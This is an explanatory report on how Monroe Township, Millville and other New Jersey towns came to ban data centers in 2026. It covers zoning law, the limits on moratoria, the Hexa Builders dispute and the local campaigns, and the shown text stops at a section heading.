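# The Data Center Bans in Monroe, Millville and Andover, New Jersey, Spring 2026

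## Why New Jersey towns were deciding on data centers in 2026

In the spring of 2026, three New Jersey municipalities passed local ordinances banning data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run cloud computing and artificial intelligence. Monroe Township, in Gloucester County, passed its ban on April 22; Millville, a city in Cumberland County, on May 19; and Andover Township, in Sussex County, on May 28. In Monroe, the developer Hexa Builders had approval for two warehouses on farmland and wanted to turn one of them into a data center. Andover officials had rezoned a site to allow one. In Millville, a company was advertising a campus of up to 2.9 million square feet, but the city never received a plan for it, according to the radio station WOBM.

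### What a data center needs

A data center houses computers that store and process data, along with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running day and night. The Pinelands Commission regulates land use in a protected region of forest and farmland in southern New Jersey. In March 2026 its chief planner, Brad Lanute, explained to the commission that an enterprise data center typically holds one company's data, while a colocation data center serves several companies. The largest data centers, called hyperscale, serve firms such as Meta and Google (Pinelands Commission, *CMP Policy & Implementation Committee Meeting*, minutes, 2026).

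Data centers are usually measured by how much electricity they need. Lanute's Pinelands Commission slides, *AI Data Center Development and the Pinelands Regulatory Context* (2026), put a conventional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts) and a hyperscale one for AI at 100 or more. His most extreme example was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon plans thirty buildings of 200,000 square feet each on 1,200 acres of former farmland, with a total demand of 2,200 megawatts. Developers look for high-capacity transmission lines, fiber-optic connections and room to expand.

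Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so data centers need additional electricity for cooling. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey*, which tracks one facility's capacity using satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that 50 megawatts of computing there requires 70 megawatts in total. Cooling may also use water, in amounts that depend on the design. Some systems evaporate water to carry heat away. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same water but can still lose some. Monroe Township's *An Ordinance of the Township of Monroe to Amend the Hexa Builders* (2026), a draft that officials pulled from their agenda in March 2026, counted a system as closed-loop even if it lost some water to evaporation, maintenance or "blowdown", the flushing out of water in which minerals have built up.

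A large data center also has equipment outside its computer halls. For neighbors, it is therefore more like a small power installation than an office building. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance (2026), an environmental group, published a model ordinance for towns that lists transformers, electrical substations, fire suppression, generators and redundant power supplies among the typical accessories. The generators keep the computers running when the grid fails.

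New Jersey already had about 80 data centers by early 2026, most of them north of Trenton, according to an NJ.com story, *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*. But developers were now proposing larger ones, and in different places. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction* (2026) reported in January that the AI building boom had so far mostly not reached the south of the state. Some officials elsewhere in the state welcomed it. In Kenilworth, in Union County, the cloud-computing company CoreWeave bought the drug maker Merck's vacant campus for $322 million and planned a data center of roughly 400,000 square feet. WOBM reported that Mayor Linda Karlovitch defended the project as a way to replace the tax revenue the borough stood to lose with Merck's departure. Data centers also promised revenue to towns that had no large vacant campus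 and therefore less revenue to replace.

### Who decides

New Jersey leaves most of the decision to municipalities. The Municipal Land Use Law, the state's zoning statute, lets each one control how land within its borders is used. The governing body (a township council or committee, or in Millville a city commission) writes the zoning ordinance, which sets out the permitted uses in each zone, or what an owner may do there without special permission. The planning board, which some towns call a land use board, reviews particular projects. Under the section of the statute reproduced in LexisNexis' *Grant of power; referral of proposed ordinance; county planning board approval*, the governing body may require a project to get the board's approval of its site plan, or layout, before it can get a building permit. By then the zoning has normally settled whether the use is allowed on the site, and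 the board considers how the project fits there.

The board also has a say in zoning changes, though a smaller one. Harrison Township, near Monroe, introduced a data center ban on April 6, 2026, but had to wait until May 18 to adopt it because its land use board could not meet in April to review the text, according to South Jersey Media's *Too many unknowns*.

An owner who wants a use that the zoning does not permit can ask the zoning board for a use variance, an exception for one property. Cherry Hill, a large suburb that considered a ban in July 2026, relied on the fact that a variance is generally the hardest land-use approval to obtain, though developers could still apply for one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The township also argued that data centers use so much land, water and energy that they conflict with its master plan, which sets out the township's long-term goals for land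 and which its zoning is supposed to follow.

An express ban prevents a developer from arguing that a data center is a use the town already permits, such as light industry or a warehouse. Many zones permit "light industrial" uses, and Lanute told the Pinelands Commission that the Municipal Land Use Law does not define the term, so each municipality interprets it for itself. Without that ambiguity, a town that has never mentioned data centers would seem to have excluded them already, because zoning lists what an owner may do. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance makes this point about the Pinelands, where a town has to add data centers to its permitted uses before anyone can build one.

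A redevelopment plan, which is a set of land-use rules that a municipality adopts for one designated area, can replace the ordinary zoning there. The lawyer McKillop (2026) describes Monroe's case in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*. The township adopted a redevelopment plan for the Hexa Builders site in February 2023 that permitted warehouses, and amended it in March 2025 to permit data centers as well. Data centers were therefore lawful on the site for a year before the ban, but the only project the planning board had approved there, in January 2026, consisted of two warehouses and no data center.

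Residents tend to learn of these steps late. According to the Pinelands Preservation Alliance's *Data Center Victories* (2026), a municipality announces a change to a redevelopment plan online or in a newspaper's legal advertisements, and neighbors get a certified letter only when a developer files an application for the site. The Alliance says residents who objected to a data center at Monroe's January hearing were told they should have come months earlier. The Alliance is a party to the dispute, but Mayor Gregory Wolfe agreed that residents had not come earlier, complaining that nobody had attended the advertised meeting on the zoning in June 2025.

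In the Pinelands, the Pinelands Commission must also approve any zoning ordinance or redevelopment plan that permits data centers before it takes effect. By March 2026, two townships, Monroe and Manchester, had adopted such plans, and the Commission had received no application to build a data center. Its staff concluded that existing rules confined substantial industrial development to two of the region's management areas and that no immediate action was necessary. They also concluded that the Commission had no authority to declare a moratorium.

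### Why bans and not pauses

New Jersey law gives a council almost no way to gain time with a moratorium, a temporary halt to applications or construction. Subsection a of N.J.S.A. 40:55D-90, as reproduced in Justia's *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (2023), forbids a municipality to stop development while it prepares a master plan or development regulations. Subsection b forbids interim zoning ordinances and moratoria on applications unless the municipality can show, from the written opinion of a qualified health professional, that its inhabitants face "a clear imminent danger" to their health. Even then the halt may last no longer than six months. Counsel Stack's *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (2026) gives the same wording for the year of the bans.

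The health exception is narrow in practice. In 1989, a New Jersey court found that the legislature had meant "strictly to limit" the power to impose a moratorium (Justia, *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor*). It struck down the ordinance at issue because the health officer's opinion lacked an adequate factual basis, according to the summary in Leagle's *N.J. Shore Builders v. Mayor*. The lawyer Guliet Hirsch calls the rule a bright line and quotes a treatise on New Jersey zoning that found municipalities no longer used moratoria to give themselves time to prepare new regulations. She also says that towns in the Highlands, in the north of the state, got around the rule by writing application checklists that nobody could complete until new zoning was in place.

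A ban avoids this problem. It amends the list of uses, which is what a zoning ordinance is for, and because it has no end date, it is neither a moratorium nor interim zoning. The statute gives a worried council a reason to prohibit first and study afterward, even though the provision was meant to keep development moving.

It is unclear whether this reasoning influenced the three councils, and much of the public argument did not take it into account. In March 2026 the Pinelands Preservation Alliance was still suggesting that towns adopt a temporary moratorium of three years, six times the statutory maximum. In Collingswood, in Camden County, an official who abstained from the borough's vote on a ban said he would have preferred to wait six months while the planner considered standards, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The law allows a halt of up to six months in a health emergency,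 but subsection a prohibits a halt to prepare regulations.

Timing and the availability of model bans added to the pressure. New Jersey judges an application by the rules in force when the developer submits it, and a Cherry Hill official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the township wanted to act before any developer approached it, because afterward might be too late. Councils could also copy the text of a ban, whereas a council that wanted a pause would have had to draft its own. The Warren County model that ANJEC (2026), the state association of environmental commissions, posted in January and the one that the Pinelands Preservation Alliance issued in February contain long identical passages. Both add data centers to a town's list of prohibited uses and leave blanks for the town's name and the section number.

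East Windsor Township, in Mercer County, adopted a moratorium on further data centers through December 31, 2027, while it waits for the state to issue comprehensive regulations. The measure is Ordinance 2026-06, listed among the adopted measures at East Windsor Township's *Township Ordinances*. The moratorium lasts at least a year, whatever day in 2026 it was adopted. Defending it as a zoning amendment that temporarily removes data centers from the permitted uses looks weak, because subsection b explicitly covers interim zoning. A council that passed an open-ended ban in 2026 and repealed it in 2028 would get much the same pause with less risk under this section, though it would still have to deal with developers' other legal claims.

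### The example of Vineland

Opponents of data centers in southern New Jersey could point to one under construction in Vineland, a farming city next to Millville in Cumberland County. The French company DataOne was building it on South Lincoln Avenue, with an advertised capacity of 300 megawatts. The tenant is Nebius, a cloud-computing company based in Amsterdam, which says on its project website that DataOne is building the facility to its requirements. Nebius supplies computing power from the site to Microsoft under a contract worth about $17 billion.

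The Vineland Planning Board first approved the site in June 2024, according to *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*. DataOne and Nebius announced their AI data center in March 2025, and Nebius announced the Microsoft contract that September, according to *Nebius*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. Organized opposition came later. Zac Landicini, founder of the local group Sustain SJ, recalled being the only person to speak about the project at his first city council meeting, in early November 2025.

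DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, spoke to residents at a town hall in January 2026, when the first building was already standing. He told them that most new data centers pollute and waste water, and that his would do neither because it would generate 85 percent of its own power and use no water for cooling. DataOne had also turned down a city loan of nearly $6.2 million after residents objected, which he said lost the city about $450,000 in interest. The city council was about to consider a PILOT, or payment in lieu of taxes, under which the company would pay Vineland a negotiated yearly sum instead of ordinary property tax on the new construction. The Philadelphia Inquirer found at least one critic whom the presentation had largely won over, though he could still hear the site at night. Another resident asked why the meeting could not have taken place before construction.

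Estimates of how much of the project had been built by the spring vary. NJ.com called it nearly half complete in March, *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (Zaffarese, 2026) put it at 25 percent in April, and WOBM put it at more than half in May. Power is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that the first building began operating early in 2026 with about 50 megawatts for its computers, a sixth of the advertised total, and saw no further capacity in use by July. News reports gave the floor area as 2.4 or 2.6 million square feet, but Baxtel lists a first building of 129,622 square feet and an expansion of 587,980, which together come to less than a third of the lower figure. It is unclear what the news reports included in their figures.

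The second phase gave critics more reasons to object. WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reported that the city had issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that work had begun without its approval on a tank for liquefied natural gas and on fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity. The planning board approved both installations in August, after the three bans.

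Vineland's example led Monroe residents to fear that an approved warehouse would turn into a data center. Mayor Wolfe lent the fear some support when he said in a video that a nearby project had begun as a golf course and ended as a data center. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance took him to mean Vineland, but The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Vineland site as a former private industrial park, and NJ.com describes it as a former sand mine. The fear also had a basis in Monroe itself, because the township had already made data centers a permitted use on the land where the warehouses were to go.

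### The first refusals

Two decisions in February 2026 showed that a town could refuse a data center. The first was in New Brunswick, a university city in the middle of the state. A developer had proposed a data center of 27,000 square feet, about a ninetieth of the advertised size of Vineland's, at 100 Jersey Avenue, where the city had earlier planned a park. On February 18 the city council voted unanimously to amend the redevelopment plan by removing data centers from the permitted uses and restoring the park. The vote came nine days after the public announcement, according to *New Brunswick City Council Rejects Data Center* (2026), a statement from Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposed the project.

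The council had little to lose by rejecting the data center. City officials said that the proposal was not final and that the electric utility still had to show the system required it, according to *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash* (Knapp, 2026). The rest of the redevelopment, about 600 apartments and a group of small warehouses for startups, went ahead. Although the building was modest, several speakers tied it to rising electricity bills across the state, and dozens of people stood outside City Hall because the room was full. The vote changed the zoning rules for only that site.

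Pemberton Township, in Burlington County, went further. Its ordinance 10-2026 prohibits building and operating data centers, and the Pinelands Preservation Alliance reports it as the first municipal ban in New Jersey. The Alliance dates the ban to February 20, but that was a Friday, an unusual day for a township council to meet, so the vote may have taken place on another day. The Pinelands Commission confirms that Pemberton prohibited data centers in 2026, and lists the measure under the township's industrial zones. According to the Alliance, the warehouse boom of the preceding years had caught Pemberton unprepared, so residents and officials wanted a rule on data centers in place before a developer came.

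Monroe's mayor met with staff of the Alliance and Food & Water Watch before any New Jersey town had a full ban on data centers. He told them there was a reason no town had one, but the Alliance complained that he never quite explained it. He could no longer make that argument after Pemberton's vote.

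## Monroe Township: from an approved warehouse to a ban

### The land on Black Horse Pike

Monroe's ban reversed a decision the township council had made thirteen months earlier about one tract of farmland. The land is at 3043 Black Horse Pike in Williamstown, the township's main community, near a Jellystone Park campground and about a mile from Whitehall Elementary School. Hexa Builders, a Princeton company led by chief executive Dipal Patel, obtained about 170 acres there in a $5 million transfer in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The redevelopment area covers 159 acres, according to CBS News' *Monroe Township, New Jersey, bans data centers after concern from residents*.

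Zaffarese traces the site's redevelopment to 2010, when officials intended the land for affordable homes. Jim Maley, Hexa's lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the site had approval for hundreds of homes when Hexa bought it, but that the township chose a different use. In 2019 the council designated a wider area, including this farm, as in need of rehabilitation. New Jersey's redevelopment law lets a council write a redevelopment plan for such an area even if nobody has ever built there. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance reported that when the mayor posted a video about the site in March 2026, someone asked in the top comment how anyone could redevelop something that was never developed.

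The council adopted the first Hexa Builders Redevelopment Plan on September 29, 2022. It allowed warehouses and other storage and distribution buildings, but not data centers. The Pinelands Commission then required changes to the plan's treatment of Pinelands Development Credits, which are building rights that owners of protected land can sell to developers elsewhere in the region. The council adopted a revised plan in February 2023, which did not allow data centers either.

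### How data centers entered the plan

On January 22, 2025, the council introduced the amendment that later caused the trouble, Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:02-2025* (2025). Its stated aim was "a more expansive opportunity for development of the property". It added data centers to the permitted uses, along with the equipment a large one needs: substations, cooling towers, backup generators with fuel storage, and utility-scale electricity generation on the site. The text does not identify anyone who had asked for the change. Maley said "interest from the marketplace" in a data center on the property began before the council acted, so Hexa probably had a use for the amendment by the time it passed.

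The planning board considered the amendment on March 3, 2025. Board member Kozak asked whether the new use would be less intense for the area, and the board's engineer, Kernan, agreed that it would, according to the minutes in Monroe Township's *Planning Board Regular Meeting* (2025). The board then voted 8–0 that the amendment was consistent with the township's master plan. No member of the public spoke. The meeting, which also covered an extension for a Lidl site plan and new rules on billboards, lasted 29 minutes.

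Township records indicate that the council gave the amendment final approval on March 12, 2025, though published accounts disagree. Monroe Township's *Agenda Township of Monroe Council Meeting* (2025) lists the amendment for second reading and public hearing that evening, and the preamble to the township's later *Ordinance O:17-2025* (2025) records that the council adopted it that day. Zaffarese dates the change to June 2025. In March 2026, the Pinelands Preservation Alliance gave the date as June 25, but its later timeline, *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole*, gives March 12.

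The later measure, O:17-2025, is the likely source of the confusion. It proposed another amendment to the same plan. The council introduced it on May 14, 2025, with the final vote scheduled for June 25, but may never have passed it. The 2026 ordinance that repealed the data center use lists the plan's earlier amendments and does not include O:17-2025.

The three-month difference matters to the argument over who came too late, because data centers had been lawful on the site since the spring when the township held the June meeting that Mayor Gregory Wolfe faulted residents for missing. The March agenda would not have alerted many people either. It listed the item as an ordinance to amend the Hexa Builders plan "for a Portion of the Commercial Redevelopment Area" and did not mention data centers. The two ordinances that removed that use a year later both had data centers in their titles.

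### Two warehouses and a suspicion

In September 2025 Hexa applied for preliminary site plan approval for two warehouses. *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds* (Janoski, 2026) gives their sizes as about 522,000 and 1.1 million square feet. Neighbors within 200 feet learned of the application from certified letters dated December 23, sixteen days before the hearing.

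The planning board heard the application on January 8, 2026, in a meeting that ran for more than four hours. By the mayor's count, a few dozen residents spoke against a data center. The board approved the warehouses anyway and confirmed its decision in a written resolution on February 2. It had little reason to reject the application, because the residents were objecting to a data center and Hexa had not applied to build one.

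Their suspicion was nevertheless sound, since Hexa described a plan to eventually convert the larger warehouse into a data center in a lawsuit filed that June. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Hexa also claimed in the complaint that it had already expressed interest in a data center by the January hearing. It is less clear whom the company had told. Its application covered only warehouses, and township officials described the project the same way. According to the Pinelands Alliance, the developer made its intention public only after the township had moved to reverse the zoning. Zaffarese reported that Hexa had no tenant for the site in the spring, so residents had no data center company's plans to look up.

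Residents had a practical reason to worry because the zoning already permitted data centers. Hexa could replace a warehouse with a data center through a new site plan, without any change in the rules. If residents had waited for the company to announce one, they would have spoken when they had the least influence.

They also had Vineland in mind, where crews began replacing a finished golf course with a data center within about a year. People describe that site's past differently, and the Pinelands Alliance's timeline helps explain why. The site was a sand mine for decades, and in 2020 the city adopted a redevelopment plan amendment for "outdoor amusement" such as a golf course. The owner built the course, which hosted a chamber of commerce event in October 2024. Two months before the event, the Vineland planning board had already passed a resolution approving 2.6 million square feet of data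 centers on the land, and construction crews began replacing the course in 2025.

In November 2022 Monroe approved a large warehouse and townhouse development despite heavy opposition, according to the Alliance. The council had adopted the redevelopment plan for it months earlier, during the pandemic, and had announced the plan in a $64.64 newspaper notice that referred to an "overlay zoning district". The Alliance campaigns against this use of redevelopment law and chose the example to make its case. Still, the sequence closely resembles that of the Hexa plan, where the decisive vote also came long before most neighbors heard of the project.

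Some of the reporting overstated the size of the potential data center. South Jersey Media's *Township takes first steps to ban AI data centers* referred to a possible data center of 1.6 million square feet, which is the floor area of both warehouses combined. Hexa eventually proposed a data center of about 1 million square feet, with a warehouse beside it.

### Valentine changes his mind

Councilman John Valentine, who had supported adding data centers to the plan, was the first official to turn against the idea. He told Zaffarese that he had not known what a data center was. Someone had told him that a very large warehouse would bring 700 or 800 trucks around the clock, while a data center would have perhaps 20 employees and little effect on the area. The planning board's engineer had accepted much the same comparison in March 2025.

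Jonathan Duff, a law student at Rowan University and a volunteer for the Pinelands Preservation Alliance, changed Valentine's mind. Duff found out about the project in January 2026 and wrote to every member of the council, but only Valentine replied. Duff told him that a data center would use up the township's water and drain the aquifer, the underground layer of sand and water that supplies the region's wells. The two then drafted an ordinance to stop a data center.

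Hexa had not filed plans for a data center, so nobody could say how one would cool its computers, how much water it would use or how many people would work there. Valentine had been weighing a general claim about trucks, then replaced it with one about water, and neither was based on an actual design. He also said he changed his mind because the town did not want a data center.

The rest of the government was moving toward regulation. On January 28, at Wolfe's request, the council passed a resolution on data centers at the Hexa site. In South Jersey Media's *Data centers on the mayoral agenda*, Wolfe said it directed the township's professionals to do more research and address residents' comments from the hearing. McKillop, whose chronology follows Hexa's complaint, says it directed the planning board to write performance standards. The resulting draft would have continued to permit data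 centers on the site, with limits on things such as noise, water and power supply. Hexa worked with the board on the standards and later said it was "ready, willing and able" to meet them.

### The March meetings

The council was due to introduce the standards on March 11. In the days before the meeting, hundreds of people heard about the possible data center through social media posts, most of them for the first time. More than a hundred people filled the municipal building, some from outside the township, and public comments went on past midnight. Officials removed the standards from the agenda on the day of the meeting, according to a stamp on the township's copy, *Draft Ordinance* (2026).

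Duff told the council that night that Hexa's proposal was the first after Vineland's, and that if the company built a data center in Monroe, others would soon follow, as had happened with warehouses once one town let them in. Ave Getsinger, a resident who had heard about the project only days before, told the members they had been elected to protect the people in the room. Apart from Valentine, the council still favored leaving data centers in the plan, according to Zaffarese.

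In a video that the township posted on Facebook on March 16, Wolfe announced that the council would take data centers out of the Hexa plan and look for a way to prohibit them throughout the township. Zaffarese attributes the change to meetings that the mayor and council members held after March 11 with environmental groups, including the Pinelands Preservation Alliance, Food & Water Watch, Sustain SJ and the Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN), a New Jersey group led by members of Generation Z.

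The groups' arguments probably don't fully explain the decision. Wolfe had already heard the case of the Alliance and Food & Water Watch before Pemberton's vote in February, but in March he was still pursuing standards rather than a ban. The crowd of opponents, however, was new. South Jersey Media's *Council seeks ban on data center in Hexa plan* credits the backlash with convincing the council. When Wolfe explained the decision, he mentioned the opposition first, then described conversations with experts, lawyers and residents that had lasted several hours.

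The first of the two ordinances came before the council on March 25, at another meeting that ran past midnight. Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:20-2026* (2026) repealed the 2025 amendment and removed data centers from the uses the plan allowed on the site. Valentine, the member who had fought the data center longest, cast the only vote against introducing it. He objected that the ordinance did not prohibit data centers, so a later council could add them back to the plan. He also wanted a simpler way of notifying the public, because people felt that officials had sneaked the data center past them.

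Valentine was right that a council could reverse the repeal, but it could also reverse a ban, since both are ordinary ordinances. He also told Zaffarese that the mayor could ban data centers "with a stroke of his pen" and was refusing to. That claim was weaker, because only the council could change the zoning, and it had to do so by ordinance.

### The mayor's fear of an unlawful ban

Wolfe said on March 25 that he too wanted a full ban, but only one that would survive a lawsuit. He had asked the township's lawyers to look for something with "teeth". He most wanted to avoid the council rushing through an unlawful ordinance, losing in court and getting a data center after all.

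His concern explains why Monroe had two ordinances. If a court struck down a townwide ban while the 2025 amendment was still in force, data centers would again be allowed on the Hexa site. Because the amendment was repealed separately, the township could lose the ban and still have no land zoned for data centers. Wolfe made this point when he said that there would be no permitted zoning for them in the meantime. The protection was only partial, because Hexa could challenge both ordinances and later did.

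Mayor Wolfe, though worried about litigation, made less careful remarks at the same meeting. According to Hexa's lawsuit, as Janoski reports it, he said that officials would do everything in their power to stop data centers, would "deny any applications for that use" and would block them until an ordinance was in place. He was publicly announcing the result of an application before the township had received it. Data centers were still a permitted use on the Hexa site that evening, and state law gave Monroe almost no power to hold up applications while it prepared new rules.

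After a short wait for a lawful ban, the council introduced the second ordinance on April 8. It prohibits data centers everywhere in the township. Pemberton had already had a ban for some weeks, and nearby Harrison Township had introduced one two days earlier, so Monroe no longer had to be the first to try. The council also discussed an exception for ordinary server rooms. Wolfe pointed out that the town hall had one and that the schools probably did too, and members settled on a size limit to prevent the exception from becoming a loophole.

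### April 22

The council adopted both ordinances on April 22, 2026, along with six others, according to Monroe Township's *Public Notice* (2026). South Jersey Media's *‘Government at its best’* reports that the vote for the townwide ban was unanimous. The ordinances don't show how each of the council's seven members voted, because the roll-call tables are blank in the copies that the township posted, including Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026), which contains the ban. Valentine had asked for an outright ban in March, and if he was present, he voted for this one.

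Wolfe told the meeting that government works, though not as fast as some people would like. He read out a letter from a resident, Fatima DaCosta, who wrote that the two ordinances went further than many had hoped. He announced in his newsletter that data centers were now permanently banned in Monroe and that the Pinelands Commission had already reviewed both ordinances.

In Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, New Jersey Bans AI Data Centers* (2026), the group's organizer Kate Delany called the votes a testament to grassroots organizing. E. Janene Geiss, a campaigner and lifelong Monroe resident, was more cautious. She hoped such bans had "legal teeth," repeating a word the mayor had used in March, and asked the state to support the towns that passed them. Neither she nor the mayor could yet know whether the bans would be legally effective.

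The ordinances did not affect the warehouses. Hexa could still use the land for storage and distribution, as the planning board had approved in January. Valentine had once understood that the data center would spare the township hundreds of trucks. After the council blocked it, the site went back to warehouse use, which would bring that truck traffic.

### The application of April 8

The same day the council introduced the townwide ban, Hexa submitted an amended site plan application to turn one of its two approved warehouses into a data center. It was the company's first formal request to Monroe for a data center. The council had introduced the repeal two weeks earlier, and neither ordinance had yet passed.

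Maley attributed the application to market interest that predated the 2025 amendment. That may be true, but it does not explain why Hexa filed when it did. The company had not included a data center in its September 2025 application, when the plan allowed one and nobody was trying to stop it. By April 8 the township had said online that it hoped the whole process would be finished after the April 22 meeting. Because the rules in force on the day of filing would govern the application, Hexa had a strong reason to file before that meeting.

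On May 12, one day before the two ordinances took effect, the planning board held a special meeting to consider the application. Hexa's representatives and many residents attended. The board voted unanimously that the application was incomplete, according to the Pinelands Alliance.

The Philadelphia Inquirer gives two dates for these events. It describes a rowdy special meeting on May 22, after the ban had taken effect, but later says the township found the application incomplete on May 12. May 12 is correct. South Jersey Media's *Even with ban, data center concerns remain* also puts the special meeting on that date, and quotes a resident at the May 13 council meeting who referred to what he had seen at the planning board "last night".

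News reports also differed about what the board had decided. 6abc's *Data center considered despite township ban* (2026) reported the next day that the board had accepted the application and would review it at a future meeting. Other outlets wrote that the board had denied or rejected it. The board found the application incomplete because Hexa had not submitted everything required. This is narrower than a denial, because the board never considered whether a data center belonged on the site. 6abc probably mistook the board taking up the application for a decision in its favor, since in every other account the board found it incomplete.

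The township later defended the finding by saying that the application lacked a Certificate of Filing from the Pinelands Commission. The Hexa site is in the Pinelands, where a local board may not treat an application as complete without one. McKillop writes that Hexa acknowledges it did not get a new certificate for the data center but maintains that it did not need one because of its earlier application for the warehouses. The certificate could matter because, if Hexa's April 8 application was valid, the company can argue for the rules in force that day, which still allowed data centers. If the application was invalid, the township can argue that Hexa had submitted nothing that the old rules could protect.

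The finding favored the residents, but many left the special meeting more suspicious because someone had seen a council member hug a Hexa representative afterward. At the council meeting the next evening, Chris Stockman told officials that what they said and what they did were "two totally different things". He said the Hexa representative had sat through the planning board's decision without flinching, as if he knew something the residents did not. When others asked about loopholes in the ordinances, Sandra Graise, the township's solicitor, answered that Monroe could not prevent a lawsuit but had been using its ordinances and studies to protect itself against one. Hexa filed a lawsuit on June 5.

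## Millville: a ban on a project that was never filed

Millville's Board of Commissioners voted on May 19, 2026, to prohibit data centers throughout the city. City officials said nobody had applied to build one there, whereas Hexa Builders had already applied in Monroe before that ban. By the next morning, journalists were reporting that the Millville vote had stopped the largest data center ever proposed in New Jersey, a campus that a company named A1 Data Center had been advertising online.

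WHYY's *Fleisher*, a report on a similar ban in Cherry Hill, describes the Millville vote as unanimous. Business Insider's *New Jersey City at Center of AI Data Center Boom Votes to Ban Them* quotes the ordinance, in which the commissioners found data centers "incompatible with the City's land use planning objectives, infrastructure capacity, and community character". The commissioners also wrote that such projects create few jobs for their size.

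### From a draft in March to the vote in May

The commissioners had been working toward a ban for at least two months. The fullest accounts of their meetings come from Citizen Portal, a website that uses AI to summarize videos of public meetings. The site warns readers about errors, and one of its Millville summaries misspells the name of Zac Landicini, the founder of Sustain SJ, so other names and quotations from it may be inaccurate.

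By March 14, Mayor Dan Dixon had told a work session that the city was exploring a data center ban and that its lawyers were reviewing the draft, according to Citizen Portal's *Millville to consider ordinance limiting large data centers* (2026). A resident asked how far the ban would go, saying he thought people were worried about very large industrial projects and the city might still want a smaller, well-run data center that created jobs and paid taxes. The commissioners answered that the ordinance would define what they intended to prohibit.

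Dixon gave his reasons in a Facebook video on April 7, citing water use, pollution, noise and power demand. He said that when a single site uses "more power than an entire two or three cities use", supply and demand push up electricity and gas bills. In the remarks WOBM quoted from the video, he did not mention A1 or any other company.

The commission met the same day and sent the draft to the planning board, which had 35 days to comment. Residents argued on both sides, according to Citizen Portal's *Millville moves to ban data centers amid heated public comments* (2026). A 17-year-old who supported the ban said some large facilities used millions of gallons of water a day. Tom McGinty, a longtime resident, warned that a blanket prohibition would invite lawsuits and deprive the city of jobs and tax revenue. A real-estate broker suggested making data centers a conditional use, which would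 allow them only if they met set standards on matters such as noise and water. Monroe's officials had drafted similar standards and dropped them in March.

The planning board found, by 8 votes to 1, that the ban was consistent with the city's master plan. According to Citizen Portal's *Millville mayor presses for ban on data centers* (2026), Dixon also argued at a May 1 meeting that data center projects often depend on long tax abatements, which can cancel out the promised revenue. He said that a typical facility has only a few dozen permanent workers once construction ends.

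A resident at that meeting asked the commissioners to ban data centers permanently. The city solicitor replied that they could make the ordinance hard to reverse, for example by tying it to the master plan, but that an absolute, permanent ban would be legally doubtful.

One Millville commissioner also said on May 1 that no developer had personally promised the commission anything. A few days later Steve Sola, a local broadcaster, argued for data centers on behalf of a software developer he did not name. He said they could bring skilled jobs, new fiber and power lines, and perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year in local revenue, depending on the tax agreement (Citizen Portal's *City meeting draws mixed public views on nearby data center development* (2026)). He wanted the city to negotiate benefits with the applicant, but there was no applicant, so nobody could commit to a yearly payment,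 a number of jobs or a limit on noise. Dixon's objections had the same weakness because they also concerned data centers in general.

### CRAN and the farmers

The Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN) took most of the public credit for the ban. Its executive director, Benjamin Dziobek, founded the group in 2024, according to SJ Climate News. CRAN had more than 42,000 followers on TikTok and nearly 18,000 on Instagram, and used social media to bring hundreds of people to the New Brunswick council meeting in February. A video of Dziobek running out of that meeting, shouting that the city had canceled the data center, went viral.

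In March the Climate Revolution Action Network announced that it had formed a 501(c)(4) organization, a nonprofit that may endorse political candidates. The announcement lists thirteen trustees, including Dziobek, who warned politicians who opposed the group's campaigns that "Gen Z is coming for your seat". Millville's commissioners were therefore hearing from a group that could also campaign in elections.

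It is unclear when CRAN began working in Millville. Reports published after the vote described its campaign as lasting "months". The March announcement claimed credit for stopping the New Brunswick data center and did not mention Millville, but it listed achievements, so it might have left out a campaign still under way. If "months" means at least two, CRAN's organizers were in the city by about the time Dixon said that lawyers had a draft. They could have helped bring about the decision to write a ban or arrived after the commissioners had made it.

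Carmona (2026), in *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history*, a report for the television channel News 12, writes that the group held public workshops and trained residents who wanted to speak at meetings, and that hundreds of opponents filled the commission's chamber. Shore Local News also mentions civic training sessions. Both reports credit the group with uniting different parts of the community. In Carmona's account, these were teenage climate activists and families who had farmed in South Jersey for generations.

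Kayleigh Henry, CRAN's ecology director, called this "a winning coalition". Carmona does not name any of the farmers, but in February the Sierra Club (2026) announced that Sustain South Jersey and local farmers were jointly opposing the Vineland data center, and one opponent spoke of the harm to neighbors in South Vineland and Millville. CRAN probably enlarged an alliance that had already formed against the Vineland project. The Citizen Portal summaries of Millville's spring meetings mention Sustain South Jersey but not CRAN, although they are too short to prove that CRAN's members were absent.

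The campaign also faced less opposition from officials than the one in Monroe, where most of the council had at first favored data centers. Dixon said at the April 7 meeting that Millville's commissioners had been "very consistent" in wanting a prohibition, and accounts of later meetings don't suggest that a majority wavered. Residents who spoke may have helped hold the commissioners to their decision through two months of legal review.

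Henry of CRAN said that young people and farmers had worked together "to stop Big Tech from taking advantage of our community", though no technology company had publicly committed to using the A1 site. Opponents called the project the largest data center blocked in New Jersey to date, according to the Courier-Post story *Data center of 2.6M square feet blocked by Millville ban* (Inaganti and Walsh, 2026). Rhiannon Clark, a Millville resident and member of Sustain SJ who attended the vote, called the result "a huge relief".

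CRAN then turned to its campaign for a statewide moratorium. It wrote on social media that the fight "was never just about one project". Five days before the Millville vote, Dziobek had said in a Pinelands Alliance press release (2026) that members of Generation Z were fighting data centers in more than a dozen New Jersey municipalities.

### What A1 advertised

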